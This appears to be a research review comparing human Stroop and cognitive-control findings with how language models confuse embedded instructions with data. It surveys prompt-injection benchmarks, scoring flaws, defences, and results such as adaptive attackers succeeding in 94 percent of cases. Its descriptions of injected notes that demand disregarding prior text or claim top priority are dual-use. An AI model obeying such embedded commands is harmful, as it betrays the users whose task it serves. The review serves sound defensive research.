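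Goal neglect fits the email case rather well, because the model had a plain rule and broke it, but the match is harder to test than it looks. Correct recall is informative in people because they have to keep the rule in memory. A model can copy its instructions from its input, so a correct answer to "what is your task?" shows only that the text is available. Asking the question also reminds the model of its task, and reminders change the result.

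Goal neglect also explains only part of the failure. Duncan's participants mostly failed to do something, such as changing sides, while the model did something extra. A lost goal would explain why nothing stopped the model from sending the email, but not why it tended to send it. The corresponding tendency in the Stroop task is to read the word. The model's tendency could come from a general habit of following requests, or the embedded instruction itself could have created it.

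### The comparison with hypnosis

Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, propose hypnotic suggestion as the human counterpart of prompt injection. In their account, hypnosis weakens people's monitoring of their own behaviour, so a suggestion can produce coherent actions that feel involuntary. They argue that a language model has no dependable monitor to begin with, and that in both cases words in the immediate context displace earlier goals. They extend the parallel to delayed effects, comparing a post-hypnotic suggestion that a later cue can activate with a planted instruction that a trigger phrase can activate.

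This would place the failure mainly at the step where the original goal is kept or lost. However, the case for it rests on argument, because *Automatic minds* is a review that compares findings about hypnotised people and language models, with no experiment that gave both the same task. It is also difficult to think of a result that would contradict the monitoring claim. Riva and colleagues report that hypnosis reduces activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that the conflict-monitoring theory relies on, but also that highly hypnotisable people sometimes show more activity there. They say that models lack a supervisory layer, but also that models have some unreliable ability to monitor themselves.

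The bigger problem is that the hypnotist corresponds to the user or developer, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, rather than to the source of a prompt injection. A hypnotised person follows a particular speaker and normally knows who that is. The human version of prompt injection would be a hypnotised person who obeys a command in a letter that the hypnotist is reading aloud. Riva and colleagues describe no such experiment. If hypnotised people ignored the command, the analogy would fail in the cases it is meant to cover, but if they obeyed it, hypnosis would deserve a much closer look.

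Riva and colleagues accept that the parallels are functional and that people and models learn in very different ways. They also expect small models to be more suggestible than large ones with extensive safety training, but that would follow from almost any theory. More usefully, they suggest testing models on tasks where a stated goal conflicts with a hidden tendency, and looking for inconsistent behaviour. This is close to adding incongruent trials and does not depend on hypnosis.

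### What each match predicts

The table's entries about models are predictions. Response times mean little for a model, so researchers have to look for small disturbances in the probability it gives to the correct output. The table has no row for hypnosis because the predictions drawn from it so far are hard to distinguish from those drawn from goal neglect.

| Step | Human effect | What one would see in a model | What would count against the match |
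|---|---|---|---|
| The model processes the embedded instruction | Interference from rules people have only heard | The correct output becomes less probable even when the model does its task, especially if it will have to use the instruction later | The disturbance is just as large when the model only has to report the instruction |
| The model judges the source | Source-monitoring errors | Errors increase as the text looks more like a message from the user, and the model attributes the text to the user | Changing the signs of the source makes no difference, or the model obeys while attributing the text correctly |
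| The model keeps or loses its goal | Goal neglect | The model can state its rule but breaks it, more often when it has many unrelated rules or when conflicts are rare, and less often after a reminder | Unrelated rules, rare conflicts and reminders have no effect |
| The model accepts a reason to comply | Persuasion and obedience | The model knows its task and the source of the text, and complies more often when the text gives a reason or claims authority | Bare commands succeed as often as commands with reasons or claims of authority |

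## Measuring instruction-data confusion in a language model

Testing these predictions requires a measure of how often a model confuses instructions with data. A useful measure compares how the model responds to the same instruction in two places, one where it should obey the instruction and one where it should not. Counting only the embedded instructions that a model obeys is not enough, because the model may not follow an instruction simply because it is unable to carry it out or because it refuses almost everything.

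### The separation score

Zverev and colleagues, who built the simulated email client, turned this comparison into a definition. They treat a language model as a function g with two inputs, the first for instructions and the second for data. Let s be a task, d some data, and x a probe, which is a short piece of text that reads like a task. The separation score compares what the model tends to output when the probe is in the data with what it tends to output when the probe is in the instructions:

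sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and E is the average over tasks, data and probes. A model that simply joined its two inputs would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs and its developer may not reveal their probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer, which they call a witness, that is very unlikely to appear unless the model follows the probe. In one case, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a failed product launch, and the probe is the question "What is a group of crows called?" If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the question.

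Their test is called SEP, short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?", and has 9,160 cases. The researchers wrote 30 types of task and 100 pairs of probes and witnesses, and GPT-4 generated the detailed tasks and the data. Each case runs twice, once with the probe in the instructions and once with it in the data. This gives two scores:

- Separation is the share of probes that the model leaves alone in the data, among those it obeys in the instructions.
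- Utility is the share of all probes that the model obeys in the instructions.

Suppose a model follows 900 of 1,000 probes when they appear in the instructions, and 540 of those 900 when they appear in the data. Its utility is 900/1,000 = 0.90. Its separation is the share of the 900 that it does not follow in the data, which is 360/900 = 0.40. Separation excludes the 100 probes that the model did not follow even as instructions, because it may be unable to answer them.

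Separation can still be misleading unless it is read alongside utility. A second model might obey only 100 probes in the instructions and five of those in the data. Its separation would be 0.95, but this would describe only a tenth of the test, because the model would have ignored the other probes in its instructions. A raw count of obeyed probes is even more misleading. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a model which refuses every prompt never produces a witness, so it appears to separate instructions from data perfectly.

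### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The first SEP scores came from models that are now old. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) reports much newer scores for two small open models, tested without any defence.

| Model | Tested by | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Zverev and colleagues | 13.3% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4 | Zverev and colleagues | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Zverev and colleagues | 30.8% | 86.0% |
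| GPT-3.5 | Zverev and colleagues | 56.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Zverev and colleagues | 73.2% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Penman | 29.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Penman | 24.3% | 92.5% |

Small models have therefore become better at answering the probes but no better at ignoring them. The low scores partly reflect the set-up, however. Zverev and colleagues put instructions in the system message and data in the user message, although developers train models to respond to users. When they told GPT-4 explicitly which block held the task and which held the data, its separation rose to 95.3 percent and its utility to 96.6 percent. The same approach did not help Gemma 7B. GPT-4 had also generated much of the test, which may have raised its scores. Further training raised the average separation of the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 percent, but their average utility fell from 67.8 to 50.0 percent.

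Penman also found errors in the scoring by running the cases without any probe, when some witnesses still appeared. SEP searches for the witness anywhere in the output, so "pen" counts if the model writes "open". Accepting only exact whole words would miss real answers such as "bananas" for "banana", so Penman accepted whole words with or without common endings. The errors hardly matter for an undefended model that obeys about 72 percent of the probes in the data. For a model with Penman's defence, the correction reduced the measured rate of obeying probes from 2.9 to 1.2 percent, so more than half of its apparent failures were scoring errors.

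Scores also vary by chance. When Penman ran the same model twice on the same 300 prompts, its separation differed by 2.6 points. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) also found witness matching unreliable in *SecOPD*. They used it only to find candidate successes, then had two other models judge each candidate three times, and counted a success only if all six judgements agreed.

The utility score also has problems. *ASIDE* calls it rather brittle because, among several versions of one Mistral model, the one without any instruction tuning scored highest.

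### Leaving an instruction alone or dropping it

When a model doesn't follow a probe, SEP cannot show whether the model processed it as text or ignored it. In the sentiment example, a model answers "negative" whether it reads the question about crows as part of the text or skips it. The difference matters in translation, where skipping a sentence would be a mistake.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, wrote 1,168 cases in which obeying, processing and ignoring the embedded text lead to different outputs. In one, the task is to list the universities in a document that contains an embedded question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question writes "California", one that processes it as text adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Security is the share of cases in which the model does not obey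 the text, and fidelity is the share in which it does not ignore it.

None of the 48 configurations tested scored high on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5 percent on fidelity but only 47.8 percent on security. A version trained with SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer answers that ignore injections, scored only 71.0 percent on fidelity but 99.3 percent on security. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.7 percent on fidelity and 85.2 percent on security.

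Two defences can also look almost equally secure when only obedience is measured, yet differ greatly in how often the model ignores the embedded text. On Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign reduced obedience from 49.1 to 0.7 percent, and another defence, DefensiveTokens, reduced it to 1.9 percent. But the model ignored the embedded text in 26.1 percent of cases with SecAlign and 53.7 percent with DefensiveTokens.

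### Innocent embedded instructions

Innocent embedded instructions usually belong in the text around them, unlike a question about crows in a report on a product launch. The translated questions that Sun and Miceli-Barone studied are one example. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, extended this kind of case in a test called DIM-Bench. The model has to proofread, rewrite, translate or change the style of a text that itself resembles a task. The texts come from reasoning problems, requests for code, mathematics, bias detection and question answering. The model can't simply drop the embedded task, because that task is the text it has to work on. Even the most advanced models in the study often failed to do what the user wanted, and the confusion could persist when the prompt explicitly distinguished the task from the text.

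*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DistractionIF, whose cases are closer to ordinary office work. Each case has one main task, such as translating a text or extracting names and dates, and a text of roughly 500 Chinese characters, such as an email thread or a draft with comments. The text contains three notes from a pool of more than 40, such as a remark about using the JSON data format or a preference for a certain tone. Most notes in the pool are harmless leftovers, but some are demands to disregard everything above or false claims of top priority.

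Gemini 3 Pro generated the cases and their correct answers. The test uses three layouts, with the task in the same user message as the text, in a later message, or in the system message. GPT-4o judged the outputs, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of several representative models. A model passes a case only if it does the task, keeps the right format and resists all three notes.

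In the Qwen3 family of open models, the larger models did worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 65.97 percent for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6 percent for the largest (235 billion), and it fell in all three layouts. None of the other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully resistant.

A model can resist most of the notes and still have a pass rate of 37.6 percent, because it passes only if it resists all three. If it resisted each note 72 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would resist all three in about 37 percent of cases. This strict rule makes following the notes look more common than it is, although the rule alone would not explain why larger models did worse.

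A better explanation of part of the trend is that small models are less able to follow the notes at all. DistractionIF never places the same notes among the instructions, so it can't distinguish models that resist the notes from models that can't follow them. On SEP, which does make this check, GPT-4 still separated instructions from data less well than GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B less well than Gemma 2B. But among the Claude models that Hermon and colleagues tested, security rose from 69.3 percent for the smallest to 85.2 percent for the largest. More capable models are therefore sometimes more distracted, but not always, and comparing models by size alone can't show whether generality is the cause.

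Su and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing the perplexity of distracted and correct answers. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the perplexity of the distracted answers was 2.24 times that of the correct ones, but for the model with 32 billion parameters the ratio was only 1.30. This fits the idea that following the notes is more natural for larger models. However, all the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, so their perplexity may be lower for larger models partly because those models write in a similar way.

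Step-by-step reasoning hurt the standard Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, but helped the three that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this design from that of size, because the largest models had no standard counterparts.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell whether a clerk who reports every email as suspicious after a training course has learned anything. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a judge (here the clerk) tells two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, which is how readily the judge answers "suspicious".

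The theory assumes that every text produces some amount of suspicion in the judge. The suspicion levels for harmless texts form one bell curve, and those for embedded commands form another with a higher average. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The judge flags every text above some cutoff, and the criterion, c, is how far that cutoff lies above the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the judge is reluctant to flag texts and negative when the judge flags them readily.

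Both follow from two rates. H is the share of embedded commands that the judge flags, and F is the share of harmless texts that the judge flags by mistake:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. In an illustrative example, a model flags embedded commands before and after some training:

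| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded commands flagged (H) | 90%, z = 1.282 | 97%, z = 1.881 |
| Harmless texts flagged (F) | 5%, z = -1.645 | 15%, z = -1.036 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.93 | 2.92 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.18 | -0.42 |

The model now flags emails more readily, but it is no better at distinguishing emails that contain a command from harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 emails contain a command, it now catches 97 instead of 90, but it also flags 1,485 harmless emails instead of 495.

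Shares of 0 and 1 need a correction because their z values are infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of flagged cases and 1 to the total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5/101, or about 0.995.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this method to refusals. It treats unsafe requests as the cases to detect and a refusal as the flag. Changing the system prompt affected how readily models refused more than how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. A warning about embedded instructions might work the same way, so an experimenter who adds one should also check whether the model has started to ignore legitimate requests.

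In practice, d' and the criterion are not fully independent. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to shift only the criterion also changed d' by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The criterion depended on the prompt as well as the model, so comparisons between models need identical prompts. The criterion can also reflect a model's preference for a certain word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, checked for this by reversing some questions so that "no" meant going ahead. Twelve of the 16 models tested this way were still reluctant to act after allowing for the word preference. In the other four, the preference accounted for most of the apparent reluctance.

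SEP results can be converted to the same scale without asking a model whether anything is suspicious. H becomes the share of probes in the data that the model doesn't follow, and F the share of probes in the instructions that it fails to follow. Penman's figures for the undefended Qwen3.5-9B are H = 28.3 percent and F = 7.5 percent, which give a d' of 0.87 and a c of 1.01. Penman's defence marks the data inside the model's computation, where an attacker's text can't remove the mark. It raises H to 98.8 percent and lowers F to 6.9 percent, so d' rises to 3.74 and c falls to -0.39.

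For comparison, Penman trained the same model on the same data with SecAlign's objective. The resulting model's separation was almost as good, at 95.4 percent, but its utility was 14.7 percent. Its d' can therefore be no higher than about 1.4, and its criterion is far below zero. The model had been trained to reject answers to trivia questions, and it stopped answering them even when instructed to.

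### Ambiguous cases and fixed attacks

Sensitivity and criterion are only meaningful if the experimenter knows which embedded instructions the model should obey. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by defining the problem narrowly. It tells the model which parts of its input to trust and excludes cases in which the model should follow an instruction in the data. This makes scoring simple, but it leaves out cases like OpenAI's coding assistant, which should follow instructions in a project's files. On a test without such cases, a model that ignores every embedded instruction gets a perfect score.

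Even when the right answer is clear afterwards, a model may have to decide under uncertainty. Hermon and colleagues show that the best cutoff then depends on the costs. If the choice is between keeping a suspicious passage and dropping it, the system should drop it when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds

C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing harmless text and C_sec is the cost of obeying an attacker. If obeying an attacker costs nine times as much, the cutoff is 0.1, and if losing text costs nine times as much, it is 0.9. A bank's payment agent and a translator could therefore need different criteria even if they ran on the same model.

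A good score on a fixed set of embedded instructions is also weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts to it. Peng and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta-SecAlign, a later form of SecAlign, on cases from SEP. A combination of six fixed attacks succeeded in 28.9 percent of cases, while an adaptive attacker with ten attempts per case succeeded in 94.0 percent.

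## Giving Stroop-type tests to language models and reading the results

Several research groups have given language models the Stroop task or a similar one. They nearly always found that models do worse on incongruent trials than on congruent ones. But a model could also produce that result because it identifies colours poorly or misunderstands what it has to report.

### Long lists of coloured words

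*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on images of coloured words. The preprint came out in March 2025, and PNAS Nexus published the paper in June 2026, when both models were long out of date. According to Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, each image held between one and 40 words, and the model had to either read the words or name their colours. There were five kinds of list: congruent words, incongruent words, a mixture of the two, office words, and strings of the letter X.

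Both models read the words almost perfectly, but they had trouble naming the colours of incongruent words when the list was long. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* puts GPT-4o's accuracy at 91 percent on lists of five words, 57 percent on ten, 22 percent on 20 and 15 percent on 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 percent on 20 words but only 24 percent on 40. People stay at around 95 percent, even in sessions of up to an hour.

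Accuracy on the incongruent words in the mixed lists fell to nearly zero, according to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*. Dolan gives accuracies of 1 percent for GPT-4o on lists of 20 and 40 words and 10 percent for Claude on lists of 40. These figures probably come from the mixed lists, although Dolan attributes them to the incongruent ones.

A score near zero is more informative than a score of 15 percent. If the model could no longer identify the colours, it would have to guess, and some of its guesses would be right. To be wrong nearly every time, it must have been consistently giving some other answer, and here it was reading the words.

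Adding easy words to a list makes the hard ones harder for a model. Mostly congruent trials have a similar effect on people with low working-memory capacity, who lose track of the goal. The effect in models may also have a simpler cause, which is that each answer becomes part of the input for the next. After several congruent words, the model's answers look exactly like those of someone reading the list aloud, so continuing the pattern means reading the next word too. An experimenter could remove this influence by showing each word in a new conversation.

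In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that they found only slight improvements, except that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could write and run code that solved the task perfectly.

### Ruling out poor colour vision

A model that only reads the words gets every congruent item right, so good scores on congruent lists don't show that a model can see colours. A sound experiment therefore needs a neutral condition, in which the text doesn't name a colour. The choice of neutral text also matters. The table shows what three imaginary models would score in a task with four colours.

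| What the model does | Congruent | Incongruent | X strings | Office words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see colours, so it reads any words and otherwise guesses | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Sees colours, but thinks the task is to read, and names the colour only when there is nothing to read | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Knows the task, but reads a colour word by mistake 40% of the time | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

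Patel and colleagues did run neutral conditions, using strings of Xs with as many letters as the colour words. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that these were the only lists on which the models made no mistakes. Neither poor colour vision nor list length alone can therefore explain the collapse, since the models could name 40 colours in order when there were no words to read.

Office words are a stricter control than X strings, because a model that had misunderstood the task would read them out instead of naming their colours. TechRadar quotes the researchers as finding that both models did worse on incongruent lists than in the neutral conditions, which counts against a simple misunderstanding. If only the X strings produced perfect scores, though, the office words must have caused some errors, so a readable word may reduce accuracy even when it doesn't name a colour.

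The choice of neutral text also changes how large the interference looks. In a related task, people name a picture that has a word printed over it. According to *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020), people are usually fastest when the word names the picture, slower with a string of Xs, slower again with an unrelated word, and slowest with a word from the same category as the picture. The paper also notes that many experiments include only one of the two baselines (Xs or an unrelated word), so the interference sizes they report aren't directly comparable.

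Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, ran a similar control on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They printed ten colour words in each of ten colours. On the 90 incongruent images, CLIP chose the right caption for the word 97.8 percent of the time, but the right caption for the ink only about 20 percent of the time. When they scrambled the letters into nonwords, it chose the right ink caption about 78 percent of the time. The words therefore caused most of its ink errors on the real-word images, although it also made some errors on nonwords.

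The researchers also found that adding a word to a coloured image changed CLIP's internal representation more than adding a colour to a word did. They could reliably shift CLIP's choices by altering the representation along word-related directions, but had much less success with colour-related ones. This resembles the pathway model of human Stroop performance, in which the word pathway is stronger than the colour pathway.

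### How much the wording matters

CLIP only matches captions to images, so Teker and colleagues also tested six open models that answer questions in their own words. They asked, "What color is the word in this image?" On incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never reported the ink color. LLaVA reported it 54.4 percent of the time, the highest rate among the five models that got only this question. The researchers made the question ambiguous on purpose, so some of the other answers may reflect a different reading of it instead of interference.

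They gave the sixth model, Qwen2-VL, clearer instructions. It answered correctly on 60.0 percent of incongruent images when given a short question about the ink colour, but on only 31.1 percent when given a longer instruction that also told it to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word drew the model's attention to it. That is plausible, but the two instructions also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that phrase. Across the prompts they tried, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent.

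A Stroop score from a single prompt is therefore hard to interpret, because asking the same thing another way might have produced a very different score. Developers also need to test each warning they write about embedded instructions. Telling GPT-4 which block held the task and which held the data greatly improved its separation score, but the Qwen2-VL result suggests that a warning could backfire.

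### Stroop tasks in plain text

Text versions of the test don't depend on colour vision. In *CogBattery*, the model is given a word and a colour label and has to report the label. *CogBattery* tested 54 open models without a time limit and compared them with existing data from 521 people who had done the ordinary task.

| | Correct, congruent | Correct, incongruent | Answered with the word, incongruent |
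|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37.1 percentage points and people's by 5.1. In about five in six of their errors on incongruent trials, the models gave the word, which is the error expected from interference. The comparison also favors the models, because the people had to respond quickly. With unlimited time and a written label, people would presumably make hardly any mistakes.

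Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, interference exceeded the human level by only 4.3 points on average, with an uncertainty range from 3.1 points below the human level to 14.2 above it. Only three of the nine showed more interference than people. On incongruent trials, these models gave the word 8.9 points more often than people did on average, but only four of the nine gave it more often. So large models can come close to people on this task, but it is less clear whether size is the reason, because the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and interference across all 54 models.

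The text version also has no neutral words. As *CogBattery* acknowledges, a model can pass the congruent trials by reading the word, so a high score on them doesn't prove that it understood the task. Some of the small models may have misinterpreted the task as reporting the word. Neutral trials, such as the label "blue" next to the word "table", would help identify them.

Two other tasks in *CogBattery* give less clear results. One is a flanker task, in which the model reports which way the middle arrow points. Conflicting neighbouring arrows raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points for models and 5.9 for people, but the difference between the two was not reliable. Only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance when all the arrows pointed the same way, so the average mostly describes models that couldn't do the task. Among those 18, conflicting arrows raised the error rate by 31.9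 points more than they did for people.

In the go/no-go task, the model answers "press" for one colour and "withhold" for the others. Models wrongly pressed on 25.4 percent of the "withhold" trials and people on 21.4 percent, again with no reliable difference. None of the nine largest models made this error. People find the task hard because they have to respond quickly. Without time pressure, the task only requires applying a simple rule, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can resist a habit.

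### When models write out their reasoning

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open models a flanker task with letters. X and C called for one response and B and V for another, so "BBCBB" was incongruent. The researchers averaged over 30 versions of the prompt. The models could repeat 50 digits in order almost without error, where people typically manage about seven, yet they were right on only 40 to 60 percent of incongruent trials, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people.

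With two possible responses, guessing would score about 50 percent, while a model that always followed the neighbouring letters would score zero. Scores of 40 to 60 percent could therefore mean that the models often couldn't tell which letter was in the middle. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility in an earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. However, even when the models answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability on incongruent trials, which is closer to the slowdown seen in people.

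Models performed much better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy on incongruent trials rose from 47.1 to 91.0 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 63.8 to 98.5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The title of *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) states a similar conclusion for models that process images.

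The models' written reasoning was just as long on congruent trials as on incongruent ones, and often ran to hundreds of tokens or more. In the conflict-monitoring theory, people increase control when they detect conflict, so the reasoning may not be the models' version of cognitive control. Some of it was about which letter counted as the middle one, and it may have helped mainly with finding that letter.

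Reasoning helped much less with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which people must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Given the instructions normally used with people, the six models sorted between 12 and 32 percent of the cards correctly, compared with 77 percent for healthy adults. A reasoning version of the small Llama model did no better than the ordinary version, and a small Qwen reasoning model reached at most 53 percent.

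A model with a strong old habit would keep sorting by the previous rule after the rule changed. In the 2026 paper, these errors made up less than a tenth of the six models' responses to the human instructions, because the models rarely learned a rule at all. The 2025 version reported 31 to 50 percent for the same six models. Accuracy was low in both versions, but the type of error evidently depends on details of the prompts or the scoring.

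*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* also reports that conflict between word and colour lowered accuracy in nearly all of its models, but 37 of 43 were about equally accurate at reading the word and naming the colour. The second result doesn't fit the human asymmetry between the two tasks. Conflict may still lower the accuracy of a model that is equally good at both, but practice with reading wouldn't be an obvious explanation.

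### Is a control mechanism missing?

Patel and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the long lists. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind these models, has no explicit counterpart to human executive control and is fundamentally limited in resolving conflict over long inputs (abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*). Patel told Dolan that a transformer can impose only a soft constraint on reading, whereas executive control would impose a hard one.

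Accuracy does decline with length, but this is weak evidence for this explanation. GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly on five-word lists, using the same design that failed on 40-word lists. Qwen2-VL, also a transformer, reached 97 percent with a favourable prompt, and the largest text models in *CogBattery* showed little more interference than people. These results should not occur if the design made control impossible. A task signal that weakens as the list gets longer would explain them better.

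Human control may also be less strict than Patel suggests. If it completely stopped people from reading the word, there would be no Stroop interference.

The comparison between people and models on long lists isn't quite fair either. A person looks at one word at a time and can forget the previous ones, while the model receives the whole image and has to match each colour to its place. The model can do this with X strings instead of words, but words may make the matching harder. Cutting the same list into 40 separate images would show how much of the collapse comes from having the other words in view.

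Patel partly accepts the point about training, telling Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data. But Patel thinks this would be a task-specific skill, not general control. Researchers could test this by training a model on incongruent colour words. If the model also got better at flanker tasks and at not answering embedded questions, the training would have produced something more general.

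Patel also rejects solutions that use code or written reasoning, comparing them to blurring your vision to avoid reading the words. Rejecting them makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model suppresses reading. But a user who wants a document translated cares less about how the model avoids answering the questions in it.

### Interference in correct answers

People usually answer incongruent trials correctly but more slowly, so the closest counterpart in models would be interference that leaves the answer correct. Wang (2026) measured this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* by giving familiar words temporary meanings. In one example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to continue a sentence that asks for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer under the glossary is "forest", but the ordinary meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". The neutral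 version replaces "doctor" with "class" and keeps everything else the same.

For each version, Wang calculated how strongly the model favoured the right word:

S = log P(forest) - log P(hospital)

Interference is the amount by which S falls when the defined word has a strong competing meaning:

interference = S(neutral) - S(conflict)

In a small Gemma model, S averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 for "doctor", an interference of 8.61. These are natural logarithms, so a score of 8.03 means the model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", and the interference would not have been visible from its answers alone.

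All 11 open models showed interference on average, with means ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. Interference was usually larger when the model more strongly preferred the familiar association without a glossary, as the pathway model would predict. But this relationship did not appear for definitions that reversed a word's meaning, such as "small means big", which Wang considers closest to the Stroop task. Interference was smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned models.

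Wang also tried to repair the conflict in five small models by copying internal activity from the neutral version into the conflicting one. Copying it at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question restored 92 to 106 percent of the lost preference in the reversed-meaning items. The repair was less successful when Wang took the activity for the new meaning from a different item. "Hospital"-type answers still became less likely, but the likelihood of the right answer fell even more. The repair therefore had to preserve the right answer as well as weaken the habitual one. The same could be true of defences against embedded instructions, some of which stop a model from obeying a passage but also make it lose the passage's content.

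### What instruction tuning changes

Even if instruction tuning creates a habit of obeying requests, it doesn't seem to make models more automatic in general. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found something closer to the opposite when they compared seven base models, which have had no instruction tuning, with eight instruction-tuned ones. The models classified nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with one to 15 other words between appearances, and the researchers measured how much the models' preference for the right answer grew.

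Repetition made the right answer much more likely in every base model, regardless of how many words separated the repetitions. In the instruction-tuned models, the benefit was usually smaller and tended to fade with distance, and in two of them repetition made the right answer less likely. When forty people did a similar task, their response times fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds over the four presentations. Like the instruction-tuned models, they benefited less when the repetitions were further apart, but repetition never harmed their performance.

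Ren and Wang also replaced the earlier answers with dots. The base models kept about 15 percent of the benefit from repetition, while seven of the eight instruction-tuned models now did worse on repeated words than on new ones. The researchers conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and that instruction-tuned models process them in a controlled way.

The experiment doesn't fully support these labels, because the earlier answers were correct and useful, and the task never required a model to stop using them. The base models may just have been copying them. Disabling the parts of the network that look up earlier occurrences of a word shrank the benefit sharply only in the base models, which fits that explanation. Testing automaticity directly would require making the earlier answers wrong and telling the models to ignore them.

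Even so, the result is useful alongside Wang's. Instruction tuning was associated with less interference from familiar meanings and less reliance on repetition, but it also makes a request a strong cue for a reply. So a model probably doesn't have a single overall level of automaticity, since one habit can weaken while another gets stronger.

### How to run a sound test

Most of the problems above have straightforward remedies:

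1. Include congruent and incongruent items, unreadable strings, and neutral words. In a text version, pair the colour label with an unrelated word.
2. Ask for the word as well as the colour, using the same items. Without this, there is no way to tell whether the model shows the lopsided pattern found in people.
3. Show each item in a new conversation before testing lists, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
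4. Choose a set of prompts in advance and report the results for all of them. The range is part of the result.
5. Record the probability of the right answer as well as the answer itself, and count word responses separately from other errors.
6. Test with and without written reasoning, and don't let the model run code unless that is the point of the test.

Testing whether control rises after conflict takes more care, because repeated words and colours can produce the same pattern. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using images of two coloured words that share no colours, in either word or ink. The model names both inks in order. The researchers tested 13 open models and measured the probability each gave to the correct second colour. If control rises after conflict, an incongruent first word should reduce the difference in this probability between congruent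 and incongruent second words. One limitation is that the model receives both words at once, so only its answers come in sequence.

The same approach would work for embedded instructions. Suppose the task is to translate a paragraph that contains the question "Which films does Australia ban?" A good neutral version would contain the statement "Australia bans some films", which has nearly the same content but doesn't ask for anything. If the correct translation is less probable with the question than with the statement, the request is probably interfering, although the researchers would have to allow for differences in how hard the two sentences are to translate. They should also give the model the question as a real instruction, as the SEP test does, to make sure it can answer.

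### What a Stroop score can predict

A model with a good Stroop score won't necessarily resist embedded instructions. Even in people, Stroop scores don't predict performance on similar tests very well. *Working memory supports rapid talker and accent accommodation*, a study of how listeners adjust to new speakers, found that people's Stroop scores were unrelated to their scores on another common attention test. Flanker and Stroop scores don't always correlate either.

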